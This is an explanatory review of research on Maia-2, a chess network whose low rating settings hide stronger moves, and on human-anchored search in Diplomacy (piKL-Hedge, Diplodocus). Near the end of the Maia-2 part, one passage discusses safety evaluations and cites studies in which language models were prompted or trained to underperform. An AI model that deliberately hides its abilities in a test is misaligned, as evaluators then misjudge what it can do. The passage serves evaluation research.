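| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

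The first column mostly reflects how Jiao and colleagues chose the positions. They kept only those on which the unchanged network scores zero at the lowest setting and 100 percent at the highest, which the table omits. The 14.4 percent comes entirely from the second-lowest setting, where the network gets about 29 percent right. The gains in the other columns are real, but they apply to positions Maia-2 was already known to solve at a higher rating.

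The new moves are also better by Stockfish's standards. At the settings where the unchanged network had missed the best move, it blundered 52.5 percent of the time. Concept steering reduced this to 32.1 percent and retraining to 8.0 percent.

Jiao and colleagues trained another version of the new layer using only states from the highest setting, to test whether retraining had worked only because the layer had been trained on low-rating states. This version still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time at ratings below 1200, so the low-rating states must resemble the high-rating ones closely enough for the same layer to work on both.

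They also tested each layer on positions chosen for other concepts. From 1200 up, the layers did worse there on average than the unchanged network, which suggests that retraining had not produced a generally stronger player.

### Facts that were there all along

A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, warns that a network can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that its later stages never use.

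Maia-2's design makes it likely that the network retains information about the board that it doesn't use. The first part of the network computes board features without seeing the rating. The attention blocks then add their results to those features without erasing them, and the rating affects only what the blocks add. Facts about the board could therefore remain readable at every rating setting, even if the blocks did nothing useful with them at low ratings.

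The 96 percent figure is also hard to judge. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. Linear probes are not very flexible, but they can still do well on an untrained network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) probed a language model trained on written chess games for the contents of each square. The probes scored 99.6 percent on the trained model and 74.7 percent on a copy with random weights. Jiao and colleagues report no such baseline for Maia-2, which weakens the claim that 96 percent represents chess knowledge more than it weakens the comparison between ratings.

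The choice of concepts matters more. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they ran a few probes of their own. Whether the player had two bishops or could capture the enemy queen was equally easy to read at every rating, while Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became easier to read as the rating rose. Jiao and colleagues' 172 concepts include the first two but not the evaluation, because they left out anything that requires search.

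So the stable probes cover the knowledge that was least likely to vary. A human beginner who has just lost a knight could usually have counted its attackers and defenders if asked. Beginners more often lack a sense of what will follow or which side is better, and the older probes suggest that a low rating does reduce how much of this the network represents. Jiao and colleagues name planning over several moves and long-term judgment as the next things to test.

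### What the new output layer learned

The output layer can only reweight the 1,024 numbers it receives, so it can't calculate variations that the rest of the network didn't. Jiao and colleagues infer that the better moves were already available in the low-rating states. But the retraining also supplied information about which moves to prefer.

One concept is an under-defended enemy piece on e5. A position qualifies for this concept only if the best move acts on it, normally by capturing on e5. A layer trained on such positions can score well by favoring captures on e5, which leaves it to choose only among the pieces that can make the capture. It would also do badly on positions chosen for other concepts, where the best move is usually somewhere else. Jiao and colleagues found this pattern and interpret it as a sign that each layer recovers knowledge of its own concept. The pattern does rule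 out a generally stronger player, but a preference for captures on e5 would explain it equally well. That preference would also explain the success of the layer trained only on high-rating states, because it works at any rating setting.

Training a single output layer on all the positions together would remove the hint about which concept matters, but Jiao and colleagues report results only for separate layers. Their method also does not make the low setting play strongly, because someone would have to know which concept mattered in each position before choosing a layer.

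Steering has a smaller effect but is more convincing evidence. Multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so steering can only strengthen features already active in the low-rating state. Strengthening random features barely helped, which suggests that the chosen ones affect the move. The probes' accuracy changed by less than a point on average, so steering did not work by making the concepts much easier for the probes to detect. The experimenters still had to specify which concept to strengthen, and they tuned the number of features and the multiplier to maximize the number of best moves in the training positions.

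Karvonen tested his language model without that kind of hint. He averaged its internal states over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to its internal states as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict the play of weak players, though it could play better. His results support Jiao and colleagues' account, using whole games and a different model.

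### What the rating does change

Maia-2 uses the same output layer at every rating setting, so its move can change with the rating only if the 1,024 numbers given to that layer also change. The 172 probes mostly do not detect that change.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in the newer Maia-3, the separate units that pass information between squares, and recorded how much this changed the score of a particular move. He repeated the test at ratings from 700 to 2500. For moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased with rating by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer, in an eight-layer network.

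In knight forks, one early head had about the same effect at every rating. Two deeper heads, at least one of which seems to follow the way a knight moves, had four to eight times as much effect at 2500 as at 700. This shift also appeared for blunders that became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in the move doesn't fully explain it.

This suggests that some of the network's more specialized computation has little influence on the move at low ratings. Litman's measurements don't show whether those heads compute less at low ratings or later layers use their results less. The ability remains in the weights either way. But if the heads compute less, some of what the network works out at a rating of 2500 is missing from its state at 700, and "retained knowledge" would describe the weights better than the state.

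### A model that never saw strong play

The natural comparison is a network trained only on weak players' games, such as the original Maia for players rated 1100 to 1199. If retraining its output layer in the same way also raised accuracy to around 80 percent, that would suggest that ordinary board features and the hint about the concept are enough. Much lower accuracy would suggest that Maia-2's low-rating states contain something the model learned from stronger players' games.

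No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, which probed networks trained to emulate players of different strengths. For many concepts, probe accuracy rose with the level of the players, whereas the results for Maia-2 were flat. If each network learned from one level alone, as the original Maias did, this rise is what we would expect if the weaker networks lacked knowledge. Two programs could then make the same beginner's mistakes for different reasons. However, higher probe accuracy does not always go with stronger play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a much stronger chess transformer and found human concepts easier to read in its early layers than in the deeper ones that drive its play.

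Even a network that has seen only weak play can be stronger than the players it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models nearly always chose their most probable move, those capped at 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, while the one capped at 1500 did not exceed its limit. The model capped at 1000 gained about 500 points from changing only how it picked moves, not its weights. The researchers explain the gain as a majority vote that cancels individual players' mistakes. The same averaging seems to make the weakest Maia too strong.

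### Humanlike strength and humanlike capability

A system that plays like a beginner may be capable of stronger play. Maia-2 demonstrates this without probes or retraining, because raising its rating input produces better moves from the same weights. Experiments by Jiao and colleagues also show that some of the information behind those moves is present even when the rating is low. The experiments do not show any ability beyond Maia-2's strongest setting, because they used only positions where that setting already finds the best move.

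Jiao and colleagues conclude that a simulated student may make a novice's mistakes without having a novice's knowledge, so matching the mistakes is not enough if a teacher wants to learn what real students know. An AI tutor, however, should keep its expert knowledge while adapting its explanations to the learner.

Jiao and colleagues also apply the result to safety evaluations, which often infer what an AI system can do from what it does in a test. They cite earlier studies showing that people can prompt or train language models to underperform. They recommend testing a system under varied instructions and roles, and checking whether limited changes to its internals bring out stronger performance. They add that their experiments do not show that language models work the way Maia-2 does, or that a weak answer means a model is deliberately hiding an ability. A language model told to act like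 a novice also has no rating scale like Maia-2's, so an evaluator would first have to establish what level it is imitating.

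## Regularized search in Diplomacy without negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time and rarely win without help from one another. The tree search that strengthened imitation policies in chess and Go, where two players take turns, does not work under these rules. Jacob and colleagues therefore built the same kind of penalty into a different search, piKL-Hedge. They tested it on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages.

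### The rules of Diplomacy

The board is a map of Europe at the start of the twentieth century, divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. A player who controls 18 centers wins. Each player starts with three or four centers and one army or fleet for each center.

Each turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then all players reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province succeeds only if it has more support than the defender. Players may support each other's units, so two players can often take a province that neither could take alone. After the fall turn, each occupied supply center passes to the player whose unit is there, and players who have gained centers build new units.

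Many games end in a draw, in which case the experiments divide one point among the surviving players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each holds. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centers would get 59, 33 and 8 percent of the point. The seven players' scores always add up to 100 percent, so the average score is 14.3 percent.

Players who can't send messages still communicate through their orders. As Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *No Press Diplomacy*, a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

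### Why ordinary tree search fails

Suppose it is fall, and a Russian army in Silesia can move into either of two empty German centers, Berlin and Munich. A German army in Kiel can also reach both. If the two armies head for the same center, neither gets in. Russia scores 1 if it takes a center and 0 otherwise, and Germany scores the reverse. Each side's best policy is to choose each center with equal probability, which gives Russia 0.5 on average.

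A tree search has to put one player's move before the other's. If Russia moves first in the tree, Germany's reply always blocks it, and the position seems worth 0 to Russia. If Germany moves first, Russia takes the center Germany left undefended, and the position seems worth 1. Both values are wrong because neither player knows the other's move when choosing. The search also has to find the right probability for each move instead of a single best move, since an opponent can easily block a player who always goes to Munich.

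The number of possible actions is another obstacle. An action in Diplomacy is a set of orders for all of a player's units, and each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn.

### Self-play and the wrong conventions

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the full game, its results depended on the other players. An agent built from human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six agents built from human data.

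The likely explanation is that Diplomacy has several equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. DORA seems to have converged to one that people do not use. Playing only against copies of itself would not teach a program human conventions, such as ordering a convoy to Switzerland to offer a draw.

Starting self-play from human data does not solve this. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted 29.1 percent of the orders in human games, and a related agent that began self-play with human-trained networks predicted only 37.8 percent. The imitation policy and the versions of Hedge they tested predicted between 40 and 53 percent.

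Another approach is to assume that the other six players will follow an imitation policy and to choose the best response, the action that scores highest against that policy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) built such an agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. The agent scored 69.3 percent against six copies of the imitation policy it assumed, but only 11.1 percent against six agents that looked ahead. A best response exploits every weakness in its model of the opponents, so it does badly when the real opponents don't have those weaknesses.

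The agents that beat it were copies of SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' main program. SearchBot also considers only actions that are likely under its imitation policy, but it models all seven players as choosing well among them. Its search applies no penalty for choosing the less human of these actions. In 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6 percent, nearly twice the average, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

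### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

SearchBot and piKL-Hedge both find their policies by simulating the current turn many times and tracking regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have scored, across all simulations so far, by always choosing that action instead of following the policies used.

Hedge is a standard algorithm for this. All regrets start at zero. In each iteration, the program draws one action for every player from that player's current policy. It then works out what each of a player's possible actions would have earned against the actions it drew for the others, and updates the regrets:

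R(a) increases by u(a) − Σ π(b) · u(b),

where u(a) is the payoff of action a and the sum is the expected payoff of the current policy π. The next policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp( η · R(a) ), where η is a learning rate. Actions that would have done well become more likely.

In the Silesia example, Russia starts with equal probabilities. Suppose the program draws a German move to Munich. Moving to Berlin would have earned Russia 1 and moving to Munich 0, compared with 0.5 for the current policy, so the regrets become +0.5 and −0.5. With η at 1, Russia's probability of moving to Berlin rises to 73 percent in the next policy. Germany's policy then shifts toward Berlin, and Russia's shifts back. The policies keep changing, but their averages over many iterations approach the equal probabilities of the equilibrium.

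Hedge is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium of this kind only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With seven players, it is guaranteed to approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition. This is a joint pattern of play, taken over all the iterations, in which no player could have done better on average by committing in advance to a single action. SearchBot used regret matching, a close relative of Hedge with the same limitation, and its results against people show that such a search can work well without the stronger guarantee.

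### piKL-Hedge step by step

piKL-Hedge subtracts the usual penalty, λ · D(π ‖ τ), from each player's payoff. On every turn, the program does the following:

1. The imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players.
2. A value network scores combinations of actions by estimating each player's final result from the position they lead to.
3. For 512 iterations, the program draws an action for every player, calculates what each player's candidates would have earned against the other six draws, and updates all seven policies.
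4. It averages each player's policies over the iterations, then draws its own action from its own average.

Thirty candidates for each of seven players make about 22 billion combinations. Because the program holds the other six players' actions fixed while it compares one player's candidates, it needs at most 210 evaluations per iteration.

The value network learned from human games, so it estimates how a game will turn out if everyone keeps playing like humans after this turn. Gray and colleagues had found that the estimates became more accurate if the program first played a few turns forward with the imitation policy. To avoid doing this during the search, Jacob and colleagues played positions from human games forward in advance and trained a new network to predict the estimates at the positions reached.

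The update rule after t iterations is

π(a) is proportional to exp( η · [ U(a) + t · λ · ln τ(a) ] / (1 + t · λ · η) ),

where U(a) is the total payoff that action a would have earned so far. Hedge can use these totals instead of regrets because the two differ by the same amount for every action, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With λ at zero, the rule is therefore ordinary Hedge. The anchor term grows with t, so the anchor keeps its influence as payoffs accumulate. After many iterations, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the rule becomes

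π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp( ū(a) / λ ),

where ū(a) is the action's average payoff. This is the earlier one-line formula for a single decision, except that the payoffs now depend on the other players' policies, which are changing too.

Suppose that in the Silesia example, people playing Russia go to Munich 80 percent of the time and people playing Germany choose evenly. At λ = 1, the search has Russia go to Munich 76 percent of the time and Germany 63 percent. Germany favors Munich despite its even anchor because Russia is likely to go there. At λ = 0.1, Russia goes to Munich only 51 percent of the time, because a stronger preference would be too easy to block. Germany still goes there 57 percent of the time.

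### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues proved two theorems about piKL-Hedge. The first limits how far a player's average policy, π̄, can move from the anchor after T iterations:

D(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) · ( R/T + M ).

Here R is the player's largest regret with the penalty included, and M is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. R grows only with the logarithm of T, so R/T shrinks toward zero and the bound tends to M/λ. This holds for any number of players.

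The bound is very loose. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it tends to 10 nats, which would allow a policy that always chose an action people choose about once in 22,000 times. At λ = 0.001, the bound is 1,000 nats. The list of candidates may impose a tighter limit. If the least likely candidate has a probability of 1 in 1,000, no policy can diverge from the anchor by more than 6.9 nats, whatever λ is.

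The proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem. Apart from the shrinking regret term, a player's penalty can't exceed its gain over the anchor, which the theorem replaces with M, the largest possible gain. In the Silesia example at λ = 0.1, Russia gains only 0.038 over its anchor, so its policy can't diverge from the anchor by more than 0.38 nats. The actual divergence is 0.21 nats. piKL-Hedge should therefore stay close to human play if one turn's orders usually change the expected result only a little. The theorem doesn't establish that they do, so the closeness that Jacob and colleagues observed is mainly an experimental finding.

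The second theorem concerns strength. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. Neither player could gain more than

max( λ₁β₁, λ₂β₂ )

by switching to another policy, where β is ln( 1/τ(a) ) for the player's least likely action. In the Silesia example at λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.16, and the most either side could really gain is 0.07. With a least likely action of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.007 at λ = 0.001 but 0.69 at λ = 0.1, which is most of the range of payoffs. The theorem says nothing about the seven-player game in which Jacob and colleagues tested the algorithm.

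### When the anchor is uniform

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, it drops out of the formula, and the policy depends only on payoffs. Each player then chooses actions with probabilities that fall exponentially as the actions get worse, and expects the others to do the same. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 to model people who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

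Jacob and colleagues illustrated this case with Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. Raising λ moved the policies toward uniform play and made them easier to exploit.

A uniform anchor gives two actions with the same payoff equal probability, even if people nearly always choose one of them. A learned anchor can represent that preference, which is important in a game where players rely on shared conventions.

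### Results against the imitation policy

Jacob and colleagues first measured how one searching agent scored against six copies of the imitation policy that served as its anchor. They then tested one copy of the imitation policy against six searching agents. If the agent and the policy were equally strong, the lone player would average 14.3 percent, or one seventh, in both tests.

| Search | One searching agent against six imitation policies | One imitation policy against six searching agents |
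|---|---|---|
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching, no penalty | 46.2% | 1.4% |

Jacob and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted individual orders in 226 human games. At λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge was as accurate as the imitation policy, and they reported that its game score was 1.4 times as high. It predicted players at every rating level about as well as the imitation policy did. It also matched that policy on cross-entropy, so its whole distribution over orders was about as close to human play.

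(Matching individual orders is much easier than matching a full turn. Paquette and colleagues' imitation policy, DipNet, matched 47.5 percent of individual orders but only 23.5 percent of complete sets.)

At λ = 0.001, piKL-Hedge beat the searches without a penalty in both score and accuracy. Jacob and colleagues report improvements of about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy, although the scores in the table differ by slightly more than 6 points. The standard error on each score is about 1.7 points, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it probably overstates the improvement a little, because λ = 0.001 is the best of five settings.

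These games also gave the search an advantage, because the program used its opponents' own policy to model them. It can't model human players that accurately.

### Results in a mixed pool

A policy can do well against six identical opponents but badly in games with other opponents, as DORA did. Jacob and colleagues therefore also filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents. The pool included three imitation policies, SearchBot, the best-response agent and an improved search agent that used regret matching and the same networks as piKL-Hedge, but no penalty. The researchers repeated the experiment with different values of λ.

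| Version of piKL-Hedge in the pool | piKL-Hedge | Search without a penalty | Imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 15.6% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
| λ = 0.01 | 29.9% | 31.7% | 8.5% |
| λ = 0.001 | 32.9% | 31.3% | 7.9% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 8.8% |

At λ = 0.001, piKL-Hedge had the highest score in the pool, but its lead of 1.6 points over the search without a penalty could be chance. A mild penalty therefore did not measurably weaken play, but at λ = 0.1 the penalty was strong enough that piKL-Hedge scored less than half as much as the search without one. So the setting that predicts people as well as imitation does is far from the strongest at play.

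Even at λ = 0, the search relies heavily on human play, because it chooses only among actions that the imitation policy proposed and its value network learned from human games. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a penalty to such a search, but not how a search without any human data would do.

### How Diplomacy differs from chess and Go

In chess and Go, a well-chosen amount of search predicted human moves better than the imitation policy did. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues clearly showed only that search could match the imitation policy. Search may help less in Diplomacy because it looks only one turn ahead, whereas 50 simulations in chess can follow a line for several moves. A player's orders in Diplomacy also depend on whom they trust, which may be hard to infer from an estimate of the final score.

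In Diplomacy, the score against imitation policies peaked at λ = 0.001 and fell at smaller penalties, whereas in chess and Go the program won more often with every reduction in the penalty, down to the lowest setting tested.

One explanation is that search without a penalty predicts other players poorly, because it models them as choosing whichever candidates score best, however unusual. A small penalty improves its predictions of human-like opponents while still allowing for opponents who think ahead. Jacob and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe piKL-Hedge as slightly better in games that include human-like agents and still strong against agents that search for an equilibrium.

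The penalty may also protect the program from errors in its own value network, as in the earlier example of the unsound sacrifice. One could separate the two explanations by penalizing only the other six players' policies during the search, but Jacob and colleagues do not report that experiment. They also did not test piKL-Hedge against people. Bakhtin and colleagues later ran such a test with Diplodocus, an agent that uses a version of this search in both training and play.

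## Diplodocus: self-play training anchored to human play

piKL-Hedge uses one λ for all seven players, so a single number determines both how the program predicts people and how it plays, and no value was best for both. Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, uses separate values. It models the other players as people who follow habit to varying degrees, then chooses its own orders with almost no penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues also used the search to generate games for training, with the penalty for departing from human play in force throughout.

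### A table of different players

The new search, DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), draws a λ for each player at random in every iteration. During Diplodocus's games, the possible values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. Each value represents a type of player, and no player knows the others' types. A player with a λ of 0.1 leans toward what people usually do, while one with a λ of 0.0001 picks nearly the best-scoring action.

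Each type follows the piKL-Hedge rule with its own λ. After many iterations, the probability that a type chooses action a is proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the anchor's probability for the action and Q(a) is the action's average payoff so far. Q(a) doesn't depend on the player's own λ, so the program can compute every type's policy from one set of averages.

Suppose the imitation policy gives a 50% chance that a neighbor leaves a home supply center unguarded. The table shows the probability each model gives this mistake after many iterations, depending on how much the mistake lowers the neighbor's score on average (a win is worth 1).

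| Cost of the mistake | Imitation policy | Single λ of 0.01 | Four equally likely types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.005% | 7% |

The imitation policy doesn't factor in how harmful a mistake is, while a single fixed λ almost rules out serious mistakes. Drawing λ from a distribution makes them uncommon, which is closer to what one would expect of a table with both careful and careless players. Bakhtin and colleagues found that this worked better in practice than fixing λ.

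During the search, Diplodocus draws its own λ from the same four values, because the other players cannot know that it is unusual. After the search, it plays the policy for λ = 0.0001.

For the neighbor whose mistake loses it 0.10, suppose that attacking the center gains Diplodocus 0.10 if the center is open and loses 0.02 if it is guarded. A best response to the imitation policy would attack, for an average gain of 0.04. Diplodocus estimates a 7 percent chance that the center is open, which gives an average loss of about 0.012, so it does not attack. If a failed attack lost only 0.005, the average would be a gain of 0.002 and Diplodocus would attack. A search for an equilibrium with no penalty would decline in both cases, because it assumes that the neighbor never makes the mistake.

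Each of these methods corresponds to a choice of λ for the program and for the other players. A very high λ for everyone gives imitation. A very high λ for the others and zero for the program gives a best response to imitation, and zero for everyone gives an ordinary equilibrium search. Diplodocus lies between these three, using a λ near zero for itself and a range of values for the other players.

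On the first turn, the four values instead run from 0.01 to about 0.32, and Diplodocus plays at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like the ones people choose.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies in DiL-piKL converge to an equilibrium in which each type maximizes its payoff minus its own penalty. The earlier theorem for piKL-Hedge covered only the average policy over all iterations. Neither theorem covers games with seven players.

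### DORA and the trouble with learning alone

Diplodocus's training method comes from DORA, the agent trained by self-play alone. DORA learns much like AlphaZero, but its search uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among the actions its policy network proposes. Its value network learns to match the average value of the positions those actions lead to, rather than the final result of the game.

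A network that starts from random play may never propose the right action. In the DORA paper, Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France looks secure, but Austria has more than 4 million possible actions, and two of them dislodge a French army. To find such actions, DORA takes the better candidates, randomly changes the orders of units around one location on the map, and adds the variation that does best against the current equilibrium to the candidates. This method is called double oracle, which is the "DO" in DORA.

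DORA played 26 games of the two-player version, France versus Austria, against five leading players, including the top-ranked one. It scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, a single SearchBot scored 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA, and a single DORA scored 11.0 percent against six SearchBots, both below the average of 14.3 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA from a different random start. A lone copy of one scored 7.5 percent among six copies of the other, and 3.2 percent with the roles reversed. So the conventions DORA learns are partly accidental, and even a program trained the same way can't cooperate well with it. A support order works only if it exactly matches the order of the unit it supports, so players who have settled on different ways of attacking the same neighbor get in each other's way.

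### Self-play with a fixed anchor

Diplodocus replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL in its self-play training, a method Bakhtin and colleagues call RL-DiL-piKL. Its networks start from ones trained on about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net, using only the actions of players rated in the top half. A copy of the resulting imitation policy serves as a fixed anchor while training updates the networks that propose actions and estimate values.

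In each training position, the search considers up to 50 candidates per player and runs for 256 iterations. The program then draws a λ at random and plays the policy for that type, except for a tenth of the time, when it plays a random candidate. It also trains the proposal network to predict the policy of a randomly drawn type. The network therefore learns to suggest both the actions people usually choose and the stronger ones the search finds, and the training games contain positions that arise from both. This variety meant that Diplodocus did not need double oracle.

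Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both use the same four-type search when they play.

Training mainly gives Diplodocus better estimates of who is winning. Jacob and colleagues trained their value network on human games, which contain blunders, so its estimates are probably too low for a player behind a stalemate line, a defensive position that holds indefinitely if the defender gives the right orders every turn. The players in Diplodocus's training games are still humanlike but blunder less, so its estimates for these positions are more accurate. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tests, DiL-piKL did hardly any better than Hedge, which has no penalty, when the networks were trained only on human games, but it did much better with networks from the new training.

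This training needs a great deal of computing power. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a language model on values from piKL-Hedge, with the imitation policy DipNet as the anchor. They report that the model outplayed Cicero at no-press Diplomacy in games among AI agents, using 1.5 percent as much training data. The percentage is rough because they estimated Cicero's total from its processor use.

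### Why starting from human play is not enough

A simpler way to keep an agent's play human-like would be to start self-play from networks trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues call an agent trained this way DNVI. It has no anchor, so human games influence it only through the networks' starting weights.

Each round of training can then remove some of that influence. The search picks whichever candidates form an equilibrium, and the proposal network learns to suggest those. An action that the search stops using is less likely to become a candidate next time, and the search can't pick an action that isn't on the list. The problem doesn't show up in the scores, because all seven players are copies of the same program and change together. If every copy stops treating a convoy to Switzerland as an offer of a draw, none of them does worse until the agent plays with people.

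A penalty would not prevent this if its reference point moved with the agent. Suppose each round penalized departures from the previous round's policy. Every round would multiply an action's probability by exp( Q(a)/λ ) again. After n rounds with unchanged values, the policy would be proportional to τ(a) · exp( n · Q(a)/λ ), the same as after one round with λ divided by n. A hundred rounds at λ = 0.1 would constrain the agent no more than one round at λ = 0.001. With a fixed anchor, the exponent stays at Q(a)/λ however long training lasts. The policy still changes as the value estimates improve, but the penalty for a given departure from human play stays the same throughout training.

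The DORA paper already contained signs of drift. One version of DNVI, called DNVI-NPU, took its candidate actions from the unchanged imitation policy in every training game. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4 percent after 300,000, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. More self-play had made it worse against opponents built from human data, and Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by stopping training early. Ordinary DNVI, which also updated the policy that proposed candidates, scored only 20.5 percent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 percent after 300,000.

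The Diplodocus paper tracked each agent through training on two measures. One was its score against six copies of HedgeBot, which searches without a penalty using networks trained on human games. The other was how often its proposal network's most likely order matched the human one in about 630 games kept out of training. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play during training and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. Diplodocus-High's score rose considerably, while the rate at which it matched human orders stayed high.

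That accuracy is the proposal network's, which learned the policies of players with λ at 0.01 or 0.1. The curve shows that the program kept its model of other people through a long period of self-play, but not how often Diplodocus, which plays with λ at 0.0001, chooses the same orders as a person.

### Results against agents and people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in games with a varied pool of other programs, then entered four of the agents in a tournament against people. One of these, BRBot, was an approximate best response to the imitation policy. It was trained like Diplodocus, except that one player in each game had a λ of zero and the other six followed the imitation policy.

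| Agent | Training | Score in the pool of agents | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a fixed human anchor | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a fixed human anchor | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from a human start, human proposals | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Best response to imitation | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start | 15% | – |
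| HedgeBot | Human games only | 14% | – |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

The standard error is 1 point in the pool and 3 or 4 points against people. In the pool, self-play training gave DNVI almost no advantage over HedgeBot, which had no such training. Diplodocus scored about twice as high as either. The pool results probably overstate its strength, though, because five of the eight baseline programs also used DiL-piKL or a closely related algorithm, which made Diplodocus's assumptions about its opponents unusually accurate.

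The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid people by the hour and not by result. Players had five minutes per turn, and from 1909 on the game could end at random after any game year. (The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.)

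Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages, but over only one and two games respectively. Bakhtin and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which correct for opponents' strength and for the country each player received, since France is easier to play than England. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High came first with a rating of 181, a person who averaged 25 percent over 13 games came second with 162, and Diplodocus-Low came third with 152. BRBot came sixth with 119 and DORA 32nd with −20.

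The lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so the tournament results don't show which is stronger. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. They claim only that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. Most of the evidence for ranking it above BRBot comes from the pool, where the gap was at least 10 points.

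A score of 27 percent does not by itself show progress over earlier agents, because SearchBot scored 26.6 percent against people on a website in 2020. But those games had different opponents and rules, and SearchBot scored only 7 percent in the pool of agents.

### Three experts judge the games

Bakhtin and colleagues also gave three expert players 28 tournament games each, seven from every agent, without telling them which agent was which.

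| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Low | High | Low |
| Most humanlike | High | High | Low |
| Preferred partner | Low | High | Low |

All nine answers name a version of Diplodocus, but the experts disagreed sharply about the two versions. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while Expert 2 found it very weak and thought it abandoned its own position for doubtful ventures. Expert 1 described Diplodocus-High as "practical" and "boring", and would have ranked BRBot slightly above it for strength. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement, and seven games are few for judging a style.

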